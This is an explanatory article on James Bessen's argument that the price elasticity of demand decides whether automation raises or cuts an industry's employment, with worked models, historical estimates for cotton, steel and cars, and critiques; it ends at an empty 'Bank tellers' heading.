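# Bessen's demand-elasticity argument: when automation raises or cuts employment

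## The puzzle and the rule: why cheaper production can mean more jobs

Bessen's demand-elasticity argument, from labour economics, seeks to explain why employment grows in some industries as they automate and shrinks in others. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University School of Law, argues that the outcome depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Labour-saving machines make a product cheaper to produce, and competition turns the saving into a lower price. If sales rise enough, the industry needs more workers than before, even though each unit takes less work. If customers already have most of what they want, it needs fewer. The argument covers only the industry that automates, and Bessen mostly leaves it to others to determine whether the economy as a whole gains or loses jobs.

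### Weavers, skills and wages

In *Learning by Doing* (2015), which draws much of its history from the cotton mills of New England, Bessen reports that a weaver using one of the first power looms made two and a half times as much coarse cloth per hour as a weaver using a handloom. Over the next eighty years, better looms and more skilled workers raised output per hour another twentyfold. Together, these gains made output per hour fifty times higher, so each yard took 98 percent less labour, the figure Bessen gives in *Toil and Technology* (2015), a magazine article drawn from the book. Yet the number of factory weaving jobs rose over the same period, because cheaper cloth sold in far larger quantities.

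In an earlier article, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), Bessen found that changes in the price of labour relative to capital explain little of the growth in the mills' output per hour. If mills had bought more machinery only because labour had become relatively more expensive, the gain would have had little to do with technology.

For two or three decades after power looms arrived, the industry was short of people who could build, install, run and repair them. The economic historian Robert Zevin found that mills without a close tie to a machine shop typically failed. The owners of the mills at Lowell, Massachusetts, worked hard to recruit literate daughters of farmers, and supported schools, lectures and a library to attract them.

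Factory wages took even longer to rise, stagnating for decades and increasing sharply only after skills and training had become standard. Timothy Lee, in a review quoted in *What They're Saying* on the book's website, dates the lag to 1830–1860, when cloth production soared but wages hardly moved. Bessen's explanation, which he gives when discussing present-day graphic designers, is that skills specific to one firm's equipment are worth little to other firms, so those firms don't compete to hire workers who have them.

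The British record is worse for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, point out that cotton became one of Britain's largest industries while its weavers' real wages did not rise for decades. MIT Stone Center's summary of their research, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), goes further and describes a collapse in weavers' wages. A growing industry can therefore treat its workers badly for a generation or more. Bessen's rule concerns the number of jobs and doesn't predict their pay.

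The book mentions demand as one part of a story about skills. Bessen made it the centre of a separate paper, *Automation and Jobs* (2019), which he first posted in March 2017 and revised until February 2019. *Economic Policy* published it in October 2019. *AI and Jobs* (2018), a shorter paper that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated in January 2018, applies the same model to artificial intelligence. It contains the same derivation and historical figures as the November 2017 draft of *Automation and Jobs*.

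### The puzzle

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) reports that output per hour in US cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold. Leaving imports aside, those figures imply that the industry needed a little over three times as many hours of labour at the end of the century as at the start.

In the second half of the twentieth century, productivity in textiles and steel kept rising while employment fell. Broadwoven textiles, the branch that weaves cotton and synthetic cloth, employed more than 300,000 US production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Employment in primary steel fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition took some of these jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. Textiles, steel and motor vehicles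 each spent more decades adding workers than losing them. Bessen calls this pattern, in which employment rises for a long time, peaks and then falls while productivity rises throughout, the inverted U, and an explanation has to account for both the rise and the fall in employment.

### The rule

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

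Bessen's model describes a cloth industry that is too small to affect wages elsewhere and has no foreign trade. Let L be the hours of labour the industry uses and A its labour productivity, the output of an hour's work. Output is then A × L. If markets are competitive and labour is the only cost, the price of a yard equals the cost of the labour in it. With an hourly wage of w, that is

p = w/A.

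At this price buyers want a quantity D(p). The industry produces what they buy, so A × L = D(p), and therefore

L = D(p)/A.

Productivity enters this expression twice, once openly in the denominator and once through the price. Suppose A rises by one percent while the wage stays the same. The price falls by one percent, so buyers take ε percent more cloth, where ε is the elasticity. Each yard now needs one percent less labour. Employment changes by the difference, ε − 1 percent. In the notation of calculus,

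d ln L / d ln A = ε − 1.

With elastic demand the industry hires, and with inelastic demand it sheds workers. An elasticity of exactly 1 leaves employment where it was.

The same result follows from looking at money instead of yards. All revenue in this model goes to wages, so employment equals total spending on cloth divided by the wage. The industry adds jobs only if a price cut leads customers to spend more on cloth. If they buy twice as much at half the price, they spend the same amount as before, which pays for the same number of workers.

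Suppose an industry has 100 workers and their productivity doubles, so the price halves. If the elasticity of demand, ε, is constant, sales rise by a factor of 2^ε, and the industry needs 100 × 2^ε / 2 workers.

| Elasticity | Sales after the price halves (before = 100) | Workers needed (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |

The ε − 1 formula holds for small changes. A doubling of productivity is many small changes in a row, which compound to the 141 workers in the first row. Applying the formula once to the full 100 percent rise, with an elasticity of 1.5, would give 150.

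The argument relies heavily on the simplifying assumptions that producers pass the whole saving on to buyers and that machines take over only part of the work. If machines did all the work, the industry would employ no one, however much it sold.

The rule also holds the number of buyers fixed, which affects how to read the cotton figures. The US population grew about fourteenfold between 1800 and 1900. If the 100-fold rise in cloth consumption is for the whole country, as it appears to be, consumption per person rose only about sevenfold, well short of the 30-fold rise in productivity. By this rough calculation, demand per person was inelastic on average over the century. It may still have been elastic in the early decades, but it cannot have been elastic throughout, and a good part of the growth in jobs must have come from the growing number of customers. The contrast between 30-fold and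 100-fold is therefore weaker evidence for elastic demand than it looks. Bessen's own estimates avoid the problem because he fits his model to consumption per person and accounts for population separately when he predicts employment.

### Speed and sign

In Bessen's model, the elasticity of demand (ε) determines whether productivity growth raises or cuts employment, and the pace of that growth affects only the size of the change. Employment grows at (ε − 1) times the rate of productivity growth, so when productivity is rising, employment falls only if ε is below 1. With an elasticity of 1.5, productivity growth of 2 percent a year raises employment by about 1 percent a year, and growth of 6 percent raises it by about 3 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same two rates cut employment by about 1 and 3 percent a year. Many people expect fast technical change to destroy more jobs than slow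 change, and Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015), which Bessen cites, argues that the pace of improvement in computing will cause unemployment. In the model, faster change destroys more jobs only when the elasticity is below 1.

This holds at a given elasticity, but elasticity changes. As prices fall, buyers fill more of their wants and respond less to the next price cut. Bessen acknowledges in the 2017 paper that faster productivity growth will "hasten the day when demand is no longer so elastic". If an industry's employment peaks at a particular level of productivity, doubling the growth rate halves the time it takes to get there. The speed of productivity growth therefore helps determine whether the industry will be before or past its peak in a particular decade.

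The historical record gives some support to the idea that the speed of productivity growth is secondary. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo claim that demand for labour grows when productivity rises rapidly and falls when the gains are only so-so. In a 2019 column on the *Economic Policy* article, Bessen replies that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century, when employment was rising, and in the late twentieth, when it was falling. The rates were a little less similar than he suggests. According to his 2017 paper, textile productivity grew faster at first, which fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's claim. Steel supports Bessen better, since its productivity has grown faster since the 1970s, while the industry was losing workers.

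### Rival explanations

Economists had explained the decline of manufacturing employment long before Bessen, usually for the sector as a whole. He objects to that level of analysis because employment in the car industry peaked nearly a century after employment in textiles, and it is hard to explain such different dates with a cause that acts on all of manufacturing at once.

William Baumol's 1967 account rests on unequal productivity growth. If productivity rises faster in manufacturing than in services, manufacturing can produce its share of the economy's goods with a shrinking share of the workforce. Bessen replies that the same logic gives the wrong answer for the nineteenth century, when the slower sector was farming. Output per hour in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year between the middle and end of the century, compared with 3 percent in cotton textiles and steel.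 Baumol's account implies that workers should have moved from the mills to the farms, but they moved the other way. The gap in growth rates is narrow and three grains are not the whole of agriculture, but unequal productivity growth does not explain why textile and steel employment soared.

Baumol's account fits recent decades better. David Autor and Anna Salomons studied 19 countries over more than 35 years and found that an industry's employment "robustly falls" as its productivity rises, according to the abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. They read this as support for Baumol. The finding also fits Bessen's rule if demand in most of those industries was inelastic by then, but it rules out elastic demand as the usual case in recent decades.

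A second tradition explains changes in employment through income. The income elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when their income rises by one percent. Ernst Engel's statistics of 1857 and Colin Clark's work in 1940 suggested that it is below one for necessities such as food and clothing, so richer households spend a smaller share of their budget on them. As a country grows rich, spending and jobs therefore shift to other industries. This explains the late twentieth century reasonably well but fits the nineteenth poorly, when Americans bought vastly more cotton cloth as their incomes rose. Cloth must have behaved as a luxury then, and a theory that treats income elasticity as a fixed property of the product cannot explain how cloth became a necessity.

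Kiminori Matsuyama removed that difficulty in 2002 by letting the elasticity change. In his model, consumers rank products by priority. As their incomes grow, they buy as much of one product as they want and then move on to the next, so each industry in turn expands and then levels off. The model can generate an inverted U, and it roughly matches the order in which textiles, steel and cars rose. Bessen's first objection is that consumption of each product took off after a particular invention: the power loom (which reached US mills in 1814), the Bessemer steelmaking process (1856) and Henry Ford's assembly line (1913). Saturation of the previous market would not explain why the booms began at those times. But three dates are a small sample, and an invention may succeed partly because buyers have become rich enough to want the product.

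The other objection, which seems stronger, is that prices changed much more than incomes did. It applies to any theory that makes income the main driver of demand. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per head in the United States rose 30-fold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than 800-fold and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell to about a thousandth of its starting level. From 1860 to 2011, income rose 17-fold, while output per hour in steel rose more than 100-fold and the price of steel fell correspondingly. A theory of demand for these goods that leaves out price therefore misses most of what changed for buyers. Bessen keeps Matsuyama's idea that wants become satisfied, but makes falling prices the main reason they do.

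In a companion paper, *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen credits earlier researchers, including Zevin, with noticing in the Industrial Revolution that demand for a product can become less elastic over time, but says they attributed this to the particular circumstances of the period. Bessen thinks the cause is more general, and looks for it in the different values that buyers place on different uses of the same good.

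## Why demand saturates: the model and its fit to cotton, steel and cars

### Ranking the uses of a product

The idea goes back to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who in 1844 was trying to measure what public works are worth to their users. He noted that when stone becomes cheaper, existing buyers pay less, and other people begin to use it in place of brick or wood, or to pave roads. These new uses appear only at the lower price because they are worth less to buyers than the old ones.

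Bessen applies this to cloth. People will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but only a low price for draperies. In his 2019 column, he writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, while by the middle of the twentieth most people had full closets and also used cloth for draperies and upholstery. By then, further price cuts brought in few new sales.

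To put this into a formula, rank all the possible uses of cloth by what they are worth to buyers, and let F(p) be the share of the total, measured in yards, that goes to uses worth p or less. People buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. Demand, as a share of the most they would ever want, is therefore

D(p) = 1 − F(p).

The density f(p) measures how much cloth goes to uses worth almost exactly p. A one percent price cut brings in the uses in a narrow band just below the old price. The band is one percent of p wide, so its contents are proportional to p × f(p). Dividing by what people already buy gives the elasticity:

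ε = p f(p) / (1 − F(p)).

When the price is high, people buy little, so even a few new uses raise demand by a large percentage. As the price falls, the same percentage cut covers a narrower range of prices and existing purchases are larger, so demand grows by only a small percentage.

Suppose buyers have uses for 100 yards in all, with values spread evenly between nothing and $10 a yard.

| Price per yard | Yards bought | Elasticity | Total spending |
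|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 4 | $160 |
| $5 | 50 | 1 | $250 |
| $2 | 80 | 0.25 | $160 |

At a steady wage, employment moves in line with spending. This industry therefore increases its workforce by more than half as the price falls from $8 to $5, but loses all of those added jobs by the time the price reaches $2.

### Where the rise and the fall come from

Bessen proves two propositions about such distributions. The first is that if the density has a single peak, then at prices below the peak, demand never becomes more elastic as the price falls. The second is that four common distributions (normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform) each have a turning-point price, with demand elastic above it and inelastic below it. If an industry's price starts above the turning point and falls past it, employment in that industry will follow an inverted U.

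The eventual decline in jobs follows from a much weaker assumption, that the total of all uses is finite. Once people have nearly all the cloth they would take for free, sales can barely grow, while the hours needed to make a yard keep shrinking. Employment must then fall towards zero, whatever the shape of the distribution. Bessen makes this assumption by setting maximum demand equal to 1, so the model assumes saturation rather than explaining it. A product that keeps gaining new uses could avoid the decline, and Bessen accepts that new technologies may change the distribution in this way.

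Economists often assume that elasticity is the same at every price. Under that assumption, demand never saturates. An industry with constant elasticity above 1 would add jobs without limit, and one with elasticity below 1 would lose them from the start, so neither industry's employment would rise and then fall.

The early boom depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which contains the most valuable uses. If that tail thins out so slowly that halving a high price adds only 41 percent to sales, demand is inelastic at every high price, and the industry sheds workers from the first machine onwards even though total wants are finite. The four distributions in Bessen's proposition exclude this case because their tails thin out faster. Limited budgets are a more general reason to expect some boom. At some price nobody buys anything, so spending must rise as the price falls from there. But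 that rise may be over before the machines arrive. Americans already used cotton cloth before the power loom, and only data can show whether its price was still above the turning point when the loom arrived.

### The data and the fitted curves

The estimates below come from the November 2017 draft of *Automation and Jobs*. Bessen states the same conclusion in the abstract of the published article, that demand was highly elastic at first and later became satiated.

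Bessen measures output in yards of cloth, tons of raw steel, and numbers of cars and trucks. He adds net imports and divides by population to get consumption per person. Labour productivity is output divided by the hours of production workers, which excludes office staff and managers. Some of the early figures are estimates. The cloth figures for 1840 to 1950, for example, assume that mills made three yards of cloth from each pound of cotton, an old rule of thumb that Bessen checked against twentieth-century data.

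Bessen mostly fits demand to labour productivity rather than price. In his model, buyers weigh the value of a yard of cloth against the time they must work to pay for it. That time is the price divided by the wage (p/w), which equals 1/A when labour is the only cost and A is labour productivity. A higher wage therefore has the same effect on demand as a lower price. As a check, he compares productivity with the wage divided by the price. The correlation is 0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel, where the two series diverged after 1974 as energy and materials became more expensive. He has no suitable price series for motor vehicles, so he estimates their "price elasticity" without using car prices.

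Bessen assumes that the values of different uses follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. Consumption per person is then

D = γ[1 − Φ((−ln A − μ)/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The ceiling γ is the most that people would ever consume, μ locates the middle of the distribution, and σ measures its spread. Differences between people contribute to the spread along with differences between uses, since a poor household may value its first coat less in money than a rich one values its curtains.

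The last column of the table, calculated from Bessen's coefficients, gives the share of the ceiling at which the fitted elasticity passes 1.

| | Cotton cloth | Steel | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1820–1995 | 1860–1982 | 1910–2007 |
| R-squared | 0.993 | 0.982 | 0.984 |
| Elasticity at start | 2.13 (1810) | 3.49 (1860) | 6.77 (1910) |
| Elasticity at end | 0.02 (1995) | 0.16 (1982) | 0.15 (2007) |
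| Spread (σ) | 1.29 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Share of ceiling where elasticity is 1 | 24% | 52% | 70% |

R-squared is the share of the variation in consumption that the curve accounts for. The first cotton elasticity is extrapolated to a date ten years before the sample begins. In the companion paper, Bessen notes that it is close to Zevin's guess of about 2.5 for the early market.

The size of the boom depends heavily on how widely the values of different uses are spread. If most uses have similar values, a falling price reaches them in quick succession, and demand stays elastic until much of the market is full. Bessen uses this to explain why jobs grew faster in motor vehicles than in cotton, although productivity grew more slowly in motor vehicles (1.4 percent a year, against 2.9 percent). He suggests that countries with more equal incomes may have narrower distributions of values, and so faster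 employment growth as they industrialise.

When Bessen combines the fitted demand with population, imports, productivity and working hours, predicted employment follows the actual rise and fall over long periods. The model misses the slump of the Great Depression and the wartime surge in vehicle plants. It also fails in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports distort his measure of consumption.

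### Cotton, worked through

Bessen's cotton coefficients are μ = −1.74, σ = 1.29 and γ = 132.94 yards per person a year. Putting these estimates and three levels of productivity into the formula gives the following results, which Bessen does not report himself.

| Output per hour (A), yards | Cloth per person (D), yards a year | Labour per person (D/A), hours a year | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
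| 0.25 | 1.0 | 4.1 | 2.13 |
| 2.3 | 32 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 131 | 1.3 | 0.03 |

When a worker produces a quarter of a yard an hour, the level that matches Bessen's elasticity for 1810, each person uses about one yard a year. As productivity rises ninefold to 2.3 yards an hour, consumption rises more than thirtyfold, so the hours of work needed per inhabitant more than triple. From 2.3 to 100 yards an hour, productivity rises another 43-fold but consumption only fourfold, because people are approaching the ceiling of 133 yards. The hours needed per inhabitant therefore fall by nine-tenths.

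The fitted curve suggests that the 100-fold rise in nineteenth-century cloth consumption is more likely to be a rise per person than a rise in the national total. On the curve, a 30-fold rise in productivity from 0.25 yards an hour increases consumption per person 76-fold, to about 78 yards. A 100-fold rise in the national total would mean only a sevenfold rise per person. If the figure is per person, demand was elastic on average over the century, though no longer elastic at its end.

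Bessen's growth rates imply that productivity reached 2.3 yards an hour in roughly the 1850s. Mill employment kept growing long after that, because hours of labour per inhabitant are not the same as jobs. Leaving imports aside,

number of workers = (D/A) × population / hours each worker puts in a year.

A growing population needs more cloth, and a shorter working year spreads the same hours over more people. If productivity grows by 3 percent a year, and population growth and shorter hours together add 2 percent a year to the number of workers needed, employment rises until the elasticity falls to one-third. At that point labour per person is falling by (1 − 1/3) × 3 = 2 percent a year, which offsets the increase. On the cotton curve this happens at about 13 yards an hour, which the mills would have reached around 1920. Jobs peak some sixty years after labour per person does, so an industry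 may still be adding jobs when its demand is already inelastic.

### Technology and trade after 1950

Bessen also uses the fitted curves to estimate how many of the later job losses came from technology. He predicts employment without correcting for imports, and treats the predicted loss as the part due to productivity growing faster than demand.

| | Actual loss of production jobs | Predicted loss | Share due to technology |
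|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, 1950–2011 | 334,000 | 238,000 | 71% |
| Textiles, 1995–2011 | 104,000 | 36,000 | 35% |
| Steel, 1950–2011 | 450,000 | 361,000 | 80% |

Trade, the recession and perhaps changes in taste account for the remainder. In textiles, technology's share of the job losses depends heavily on the period. Bessen's employment figures imply that technology caused 88 percent of the losses between 1950 and 1995, but most of the losses after that have other causes. He attributes these later losses mainly to the collapse of American clothing manufacturers, who had been the mills' customers. Imports of cloth itself were small, at 8.9 percent of domestic production in 2005.

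These shares are rough estimates. The predictions for 2011 extend each curve well past the last year of its sample, and in textiles the model predicts 98,000 workers when the industry had only 16,000. The method also attributes all productivity growth to technology. If foreign competition closed the least efficient mills, average output per hour would rise, and the method would attribute some of the job losses from trade to technology.

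### How far to trust the fit

An R-squared above 0.98 is less impressive here than in most research, because productivity and consumption both rose for most of the period, and a flexible curve will fit almost any two series that do so. One of Bessen's own checks shows the problem. He was concerned that a surge in demand might itself change productivity, for example by leading firms to bring in less efficient equipment or workers. So he replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler quadratic version of his regression and compared the predictions. The two sets of predictions had a correlation of 0.971 for textiles and 0.987 for steel.

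Bessen finds this reassuring, since a demand shock cannot change the date. But it also means that for cotton and steel the date alone predicts demand almost as well as productivity does, so any cause that changed steadily over the decades could explain part of the pattern. For the early cotton market, Zevin listed several such causes, including rising incomes, the growth of towns and cheaper transport.

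In motor vehicles the correlation is only 0.751, so the data there can better separate productivity from the passage of time. The two differ most in 1910, before Ford's assembly line, when productivity was far below its 1920 level. But the data for 1910 are thin. Bessen took vehicle production from a Wikipedia page and estimated the number of production workers from a one percent census sample.

Rising income is the most obvious alternative to falling prices as an explanation for changes in demand. Bessen allows for it by adding a term that lets the value people place on leisure change with their wages. The term is not statistically significant in any of the three industries, and he omits it from his preferred estimates. Omitting it makes little difference for cotton. For cars, including it raises the estimated spread from 0.49 to 1.61, with a standard error of 1.17, so the data only weakly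 constrain the shape of the curve on which the elasticity of 6.77 depends.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. At the same starting levels of productivity, the coefficients of Bessen's quadratic regression give elasticities of about 1.4 for cotton, 3.7 for steel and 2.6 for vehicles. All three are still above 1, and the regression firmly rejects a constant elasticity in every industry. The claim that demand started elastic and became less so therefore looks much safer than any particular estimate.

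Cotton fits the model less well when Bessen uses actual prices relative to wages instead of productivity. Demand then turns inelastic at about 10 yards per person rather than 32, which would put the turning point in the 1820s, and the rule would explain much less of the century's growth in mill jobs. He prefers the productivity version because wholesale prices are volatile. That is a fair reason, since noise in the price series would make demand look less responsive than it was, but the length of cotton's elastic phase is still uncertain by several decades.

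Bessen's model requires either that a product has no close substitutes or that their prices change little, as he notes in a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019) that grew out of the NBER paper. In the 2017 draft, he argues that the early rivals of cotton, steel and cars were technologically stagnant and soon beaten. Wool cost $0.75 a pound in Philadelphia in 1820, compared with $0.15 for cotton sheeting. Steel rails became cheaper than iron ones by 1883, and American output of carriages and buggies fell from 538,000 in 1914 to 34,000 in 1921. Because these rivals lost early, their prices should not distort the curve in later years. Their defeat also suggests that part of the early boom came from taking over existing markets, in which case some of the new jobs in steel and cars replaced jobs in iron and carriages. Since the 1970s steel has faced competition from aluminium,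 which Bessen thinks may help explain the poorer fit in those years.

Bessen also doesn't adjust his quantities for quality, so a car built in 1910 counts the same as one built in 2007. He replies that this understates both output and productivity, so the employment predictions remain consistent. That works for predicting jobs, but it means saturation describes only the number of units people want, since people who don't want another car may still pay for a better one.

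Bessen ends the textile and steel samples where he does because his consumption figures miss the cloth in imported clothes and the steel in imported machinery. He reports that small changes in the cutoff year make little difference. But clothing imports had already been growing for years by 1996, so the textile figures probably understate consumption towards the end of the sample, and the elasticity of 0.02 may be too low.

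The choice of industries is harder to defend. Cotton, steel and cars are famous because they grew enormous, which usually takes a long period of rising demand. Industries that mechanised and shrank from the start would not appear in such a sample. In the companion paper, Bessen acknowledges that not all industries behaved this way and that the leading ones were "precisely those industries characterized by rapid growth". He cites research that finds the inverted U widely in manufacturing, and his propositions show that many distributions could produce it. Neither establishes how common strongly elastic demand is among industries that are about to automate. In the NBER paper, Bessen accepts that new technologies are not guaranteed to enter markets with preferences like those for cloth, steel and cars.

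## The conditions the rule depends on, and tests beyond the three industries

### From labour costs to prices

In Bessen's model, an elasticity above 1 is enough to add jobs because labour is the only cost and buyers receive the whole saving. Most products also need materials, energy and equipment, and producers may keep part of a saving as profit. Suppose labour makes up a share s of a product's cost, and producers pass on a fraction t of any cost saving. When output per hour rises by one percent, the labour cost of a unit falls by about one percent, its total cost by s percent and its price by s × t percent. Sales rise by ε × s × t percent, but each unit needs one percent less labour. The industry therefore adds jobs only if

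ε > 1/(s t).

| Labour share of cost (s) | Pass-through (t) | Elasticity needed to add jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the simple model predicts that a one percent gain in productivity raises employment by 0.5 percent. With the labour share and pass-through in the third row, the same gain cuts employment by 0.28 percent. If automation reduces only labour costs, the elasticity needed to keep employment from falling also rises over time. Doubling output per hour would cut labour's share of cost from 60 to 43 percent and raise the required elasticity to 2.9.

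Machines also cost money, and *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) includes this cost in a model of industrial robots. In the simplest case, where production uses no other capital, an automating industry loses jobs relative to others if the elasticity is below 1/(πs), where π is the proportion by which a robot is cheaper than a worker. If a robot does a task for 30 percent less than a worker, the elasticity would have to be above 3.3 for the industry to gain jobs relative to others, even if labour were the whole cost and buyers received the whole saving. Other capital raises the threshold further, and Acemoglu and Restrepo think plausible elasticities are well below it.

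The threshold returns to 1 if producers pass on the whole saving and labour's share of cost stays constant as productivity grows. With a constant share, the other costs of a unit fall as fast as its labour cost, so a one percent rise in productivity lowers the price by one percent. In a footnote to the 2017 draft, Bessen relies on this condition to justify using productivity in place of prices. That condition may hold less well now. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is automation labor-displacing?*, find that productivity growth did not reduce labour's share in the 1970s but has done so increasingly since. When labour's share falls, prices fall more slowly relative to wages than productivity rises, and an elasticity slightly above 1 is no longer enough to prevent job losses.

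These thresholds don't apply to most of Bessen's historical estimates, which measure how consumption responded to productivity. Those estimates already include whatever pass-through took place, so the right threshold for them is 1. Problems arise when someone uses a price elasticity from a study of today's consumers in the rule without adjusting the threshold.

### Partial and full automation

The rule also requires automation to be partial, and Bessen argues that full automation has been rare. He reports in the NBER paper that most of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census still existed in some form in 2010. Some, such as boarding-house keepers, had disappeared because people stopped wanting the service. Others, such as telegraph operators, had disappeared because another technology made the service obsolete. He attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, mainly to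 automation.

The count covers job titles, though, so an occupation that loses nine-tenths of its workers still counts as surviving. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) gives automatic telephone switching as an example of a technology that applied to so many of an occupation's tasks that demand for its workers fell sharply. But Bessen does not count telephone operators as a lost occupation, because some remain.

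Nearly full automation can also affect employment in much the same way as full automation. When machines take over 98 percent of the labour needed to make each unit of a product, employment stays the same if sales rise 50-fold, and in weaving they rose by more than that. At 99.9 percent, sales would have to rise 1,000-fold, and few markets could grow that much before buyers had all they wanted.

Elevator operators had few tasks, which may help explain why they were the exception. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas considers a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If 19 other tasks remain in the job, the firm still needs the worker. If it is the last task, automating it saves the firm the entire wage, so the firm has much more reason to invest. If this argument is right, firms will work hardest to automate jobs that are already almost fully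 automated.

In partly automated jobs, the effect on employment depends a lot on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. In the standard theory, with competitive firms and a fixed wage, employment rises only if the elasticity of demand exceeds the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when machines become one percent cheaper relative to labour. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) illustrates easy and difficult substitution with elasticities of substitution of 5 and 0.5. At 0.5, employment could rise even if demand were fairly inelastic, but at 5, a demand elasticity of 4 would not be enough.

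*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) similarly warns that an elasticity of demand above 1 can go with large job losses. It simulates a labour market in which AI systems compete with people for positions. Unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points when the elasticity is 1.5, and by only 0.7 points when it is 4. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in both cases, but at the higher elasticity firms grow enough to put it in new positions and keep most of their staff. The exact numbers depend on how the simulation sets up hiring and firing.

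### Occupations, wages and the whole economy

An industry can grow while one of its occupations disappears. In *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*, a 2016 column, Bessen gives the example of typesetters, who lost their work to graphic designers with computers. He estimates that average computer use in an American occupation was associated with 1.7 percent faster employment growth a year. But occupations grew more slowly when other occupations in the same industry used computers, and subtracting this effect leaves a net gain of only 0.45 percent a year. Low-wage occupations tended to lose jobs and high-wage ones to gain them. Bessen cautions that computers may not have caused these differences.

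The rule also takes wages as given. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day until technology lets each make ten. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs, while the tenth, now more productive, may well earn more. Employment and pay can therefore move in opposite directions, both in a shrinking industry and in a growing one like early weaving.

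Adding up the effects on individual industries doesn't give the effect on the whole economy either, because customers can spend what they save on one product on others. In the cloth example, a price cut from $5 to $2 a yard reduces total spending on cloth from $250 to $160. The mills lose jobs, but their customers have $90 more to spend elsewhere. When demand is elastic, a price cut raises spending on cloth, and other industries lose sales unless incomes grow. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues that past savings on goods went largely to services, which now account for about two-thirds of American consumer spending, and that services pay a larger share of their value added to workers.

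This adjustment depends on people having the income to spend. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models what happens when workers who lose their jobs spend less. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, saving the firm $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. But if ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 of this, and its rivals lose the rest. Each firm therefore has reason to keep automating beyond the point that would maximise their joint profits. With these proportions and a very large number of firms, they automate twice as much as they would if they could agree on a limit.

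In the basic version of this model, every firm's output is fixed, so lower costs cannot increase sales and create jobs as they can under Bessen's rule. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let output vary in an extension and find that more productive AI makes the excess larger. The result still depends on the model's assumption about how much income displaced workers recover. If they quickly found equally well-paid work, the loss of sales would disappear. The model shows how automation could reduce demand across firms, but not how large the effect is.

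### Computer use in 227 industries

Bessen's main test outside cotton, steel and cars appears in the 2017 draft but not in the abstract of the February 2019 revision. He reasons that if manufacturing markets are closer to saturation than others, computers should harm employment more in manufacturing. Six government surveys between 1984 and 2003 asked people whether they used a computer at work. For each of 227 industries, Bessen calculates computer users' share of hours worked and compares it with the growth in total hours until the next survey, or until 2007 for the last survey. He assumes that productivity grows in proportion to computer use.

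The table gives the estimated contribution of average computer use to employment growth, in percent a year. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent significance level.

| Method | Outside manufacturing | Manufacturing | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +1.3 | −3.5* | 0.010 |
| Controls for offshoring and education | +1.0 | −4.2* | 0.006 |
| Industry fixed effects | −2.2 | −9.0* | 0.003 |
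| Instrumented | +2.5* | +0.2 | 0.124 |

Manufacturing does worse in every row, as Bessen predicted. The evidence that computers add jobs elsewhere is much weaker, since only one of the four estimates is significantly positive. Both estimates turn negative with fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between industries by comparing each industry with itself over time. The estimated loss of 9 percent a year in manufacturing seems too large to take at face value, and Bessen notes that the short series of surveys makes these estimates imprecise.

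The instrumented estimates address the possibility that fast-growing industries buy more computers because they are growing. Bessen predicts computer use from how sedentary an industry's jobs were in 1977, before most workplaces had computers. He finds that sedentary occupations grew no faster than others in the 1960s and 1970s but grew faster from the 1980s onwards, which he takes as evidence that sedentary work affects employment only through computers. But other changes after 1980, such as the movement of factory work abroad, could also have favoured desk jobs. His statistical test indicates that the ordinary estimate for manufacturing is biased, and the job losses there disappear in the instrumented estimate.

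A deeper weakness of the test is that Bessen doesn't measure demand elasticity in any of the 227 industries. He infers from the history of deindustrialisation that demand for manufactured goods is less elastic. Manufacturing differs from services in many other ways, including foreign competition and the kind of work that computers do there. Adjusting for import growth hardly changes his basic estimates, but that rules out only one alternative explanation. A more direct test would measure each industry's elasticity first and then check whether computers added jobs where it was high.

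### Bank tellers

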